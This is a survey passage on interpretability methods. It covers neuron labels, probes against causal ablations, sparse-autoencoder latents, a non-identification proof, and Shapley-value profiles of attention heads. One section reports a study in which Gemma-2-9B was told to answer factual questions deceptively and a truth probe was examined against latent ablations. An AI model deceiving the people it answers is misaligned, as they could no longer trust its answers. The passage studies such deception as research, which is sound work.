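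Newer methods label the units themselves. *LINE* (2026) has a language model propose and refine a neuron's label, then tests the label by editing the concept out of photographs. Removing the volcano from an image reduced the activation of a "volcano" neuron to nearly zero. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenter changed the concept directly, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) distinguishes explanations of what activates a neuron from those of what the neuron changes in the output, and argues that an ideal explanation would cover both.

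### Bracket sequences

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested the second and third claims on a task where the right computation is known. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. In "([{}])", the nesting depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. To predict a closing bracket, a model must identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

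Probes could read both the depth and the distance between brackets from the residual stream. On the harder versions of the task, the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, but ablating the directions it used didn't reduce accuracy at all. Ablating a two-dimensional subspace for distance had almost no effect, whereas ablating random subspaces of the same size did substantial damage.

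The models' accuracy depended instead on a connection in the second layer, where each closing bracket attends almost entirely to its matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked this connection, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random connection. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one fully restored performance, but only when the activations came from after the second layer's attention step. Copying earlier activations had no effect.

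The experiment shows that accurate decoding is poor evidence that a particular direction matters for the output, but the models may still use depth or distance. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues showed that the same directions help determine where the second layer attends. Copies of the information may also have survived the ablation, as in Jiang's experiments. The models are tiny, and retrieving one earlier token solves the task, so the gap between decoding and importance may be smaller on other tasks.

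### A truth probe split into latents

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used an existing truth probe. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder first by how closely each latent's direction matches the probe, then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to the latent. The top 200 latents in each ranking shared only 22 members.

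Ablating 16 latents from both lists changed 13% of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

Part of the gap also comes from ranking latents by the probe's weights alone, which ignores how active each latent is. A latent can point in exactly the probe's direction and contribute nothing because it never fires. Ablating latents selected by their actual contribution to the probe's output changed 17.6% of answers, so the probe was useful when activity was also taken into account.

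### Why natural prompts are not enough

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that the problem is more general than badly chosen probes. Suppose a researcher has two prompts, with activations (1, 2) and (3, 2) and outputs 0 and 1. Many functions fit these observations, including

$$F_t(x)=\tfrac12(x_1-1)+t\,(x_2-2)$$

for any number $t$. The second coordinate is 2 on both prompts, so the added slope $t$ never shows. Now take a latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its amount in the activation rises with the output, so its correlation is perfect whatever $t$ is. But adding one unit of this direction changes the output by $0.3+0.8t$. With $t=0$ the output rises by 0.3, and with $t=-1$ it falls by 0.5. The observations fix neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

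The general proof works the same way. Let $V$ contain all the directions in which activations differ between the observed prompts, together with their combinations. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to all of them, and add a slope in that direction:

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_1)$$

Here $x_1$ is the activation on one of the prompts. The new function gives the same output on every prompt, so every correlation, average difference and probe weight stays the same. But the effect of an intervention that changes the activation by $\bar u$ on average now differs by $\bar u\cdot\zeta$. Unless $\bar u$ lies in $V$, one can choose $\zeta$ to make this difference any number.

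The proof compares possible networks, but a researcher has one particular network and can calculate its gradients or run the intervention. The proof also no longer applies if natural prompts vary the activations in every direction. In practice, they may vary them in far fewer. Guo and colleagues had at most 11 test prompts for each combination of task, answer and length, so their activations varied in at most ten directions within each combination. Nearly all of a typical steering intervention lay outside those directions.

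Their second theorem explains what goes wrong when a probe predicts an intervention. The error has three sources:

- The output may be curved, so that the slope between prompts differs from the local slope.
- Other activations may change along with the latent on natural prompts but stay fixed during the intervention. If two units are always equal and the network uses only the second, a probe on the first predicts perfectly, but changing the first does nothing.
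- The size of the change and the network's sensitivity to it may vary together across prompts, as when one ablates a latent that is rarely active.

### Gradients against probes

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on four language models and 11 tasks, such as recalling capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterward as an illustration, so the evidence comes from the results across all tasks.

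The next two columns show how often each method predicted whether ablating a single latent would raise or lower the log-probability of the answer. The last column shows how often the probe predicted almost no change but the gradient predicted a noticeable one.

| Model | Gradient right | Probe right | Probe predicts almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
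| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probes score below chance partly because a prediction of exactly zero counts as wrong. Each probe uses only the last token, so it predicts zero effect from removing the many latents that activate only on earlier tokens. Llama had few such cases and its probe was still usually wrong, but that result comes from only 23 latent-task pairs.

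Steering avoids this difficulty because the experimenter changes the last token directly. For small changes, the gradients were almost exactly right, while the probes' coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. At five times a latent's maximum activation, most gradient predictions also failed.

The non-identification proof is an objection to predicting an intervention's effect from a label based only on natural inputs. It doesn't apply to Shapley values computed from ablations, because ablations are interventions. Gradients can quickly estimate the effects of small changes, but like leave-one-out tests, they miss backup components that stay inactive until others are removed.

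### Profiles over many payoffs

A unit's scores on many payoffs may identify its meaning even if one score can't. Dixit and colleagues gave each neuron of their digit classifiers a separate Shapley value for each digit. The scores for 4 and 9 were the most similar, which suggests that the network uses many of the same neurons for both. Recognizing a 9 used the most neurons and recognizing a 1 the fewest. Their profiles of Mixtral's experts also separated arithmetic from languages in the later layers.

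Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, scored the 144 attention heads of BERT and RoBERTa on 67 grammatical constructions, then grouped constructions that relied on similar heads. One group contained seven constructions about words such as "ever", which are unacceptable in sentences like "The truck has ever tipped over". The same group contained irregular past participles, which have no obvious connection to such words. They tested the groups by removing the ten highest-scoring heads for one construction and measuring the damage to all the others. Damage concentrated within a group is evidence that its constructions share heads, but it doesn't show what those heads compute.

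A profile can narrow this down if the payoffs separate rival labels. Suppose a head scores highly on sums written in digits. It might respond to digits or help with addition, and more sums of the same kind won't settle the matter. Two further payoffs would:

| Payoff | Expected score if the head handles digits | Expected score if it handles addition |
|---|---|---|
| Sums written in digits | High | High |
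| Sums written in words | Low | High |
| Comparing dates written in digits | High | Low |

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied attention heads that seem to help language models choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. Ablating these heads did about 30 times more damage in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million, perhaps because the larger model has more redundant heads. Yet the role of the small model's heads is less certain. Changing the word's position or part of speech disrupted their behavior more than it did in the larger model, so they may be doing something simpler than choosing between meanings.

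A label may also hold only in some contexts. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that when tasks share a head, the facts the head responds to and its effect on later components may change with the task. An uninformative profile may mean that the analysis used the wrong players. In some of the networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), single units did not specialize by task, but removing one subspace mainly harmed one task and removing another mainly harmed a second.

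A profile of Shapley values supports a label such as "needed for addition" if the payoffs rule out the obvious alternatives and the pattern holds on new examples. To support a label such as "represents the number to be carried", the activation should also follow that number on new sums, and replacing it with the activation for a different number should change the model's answer by the corresponding amount.
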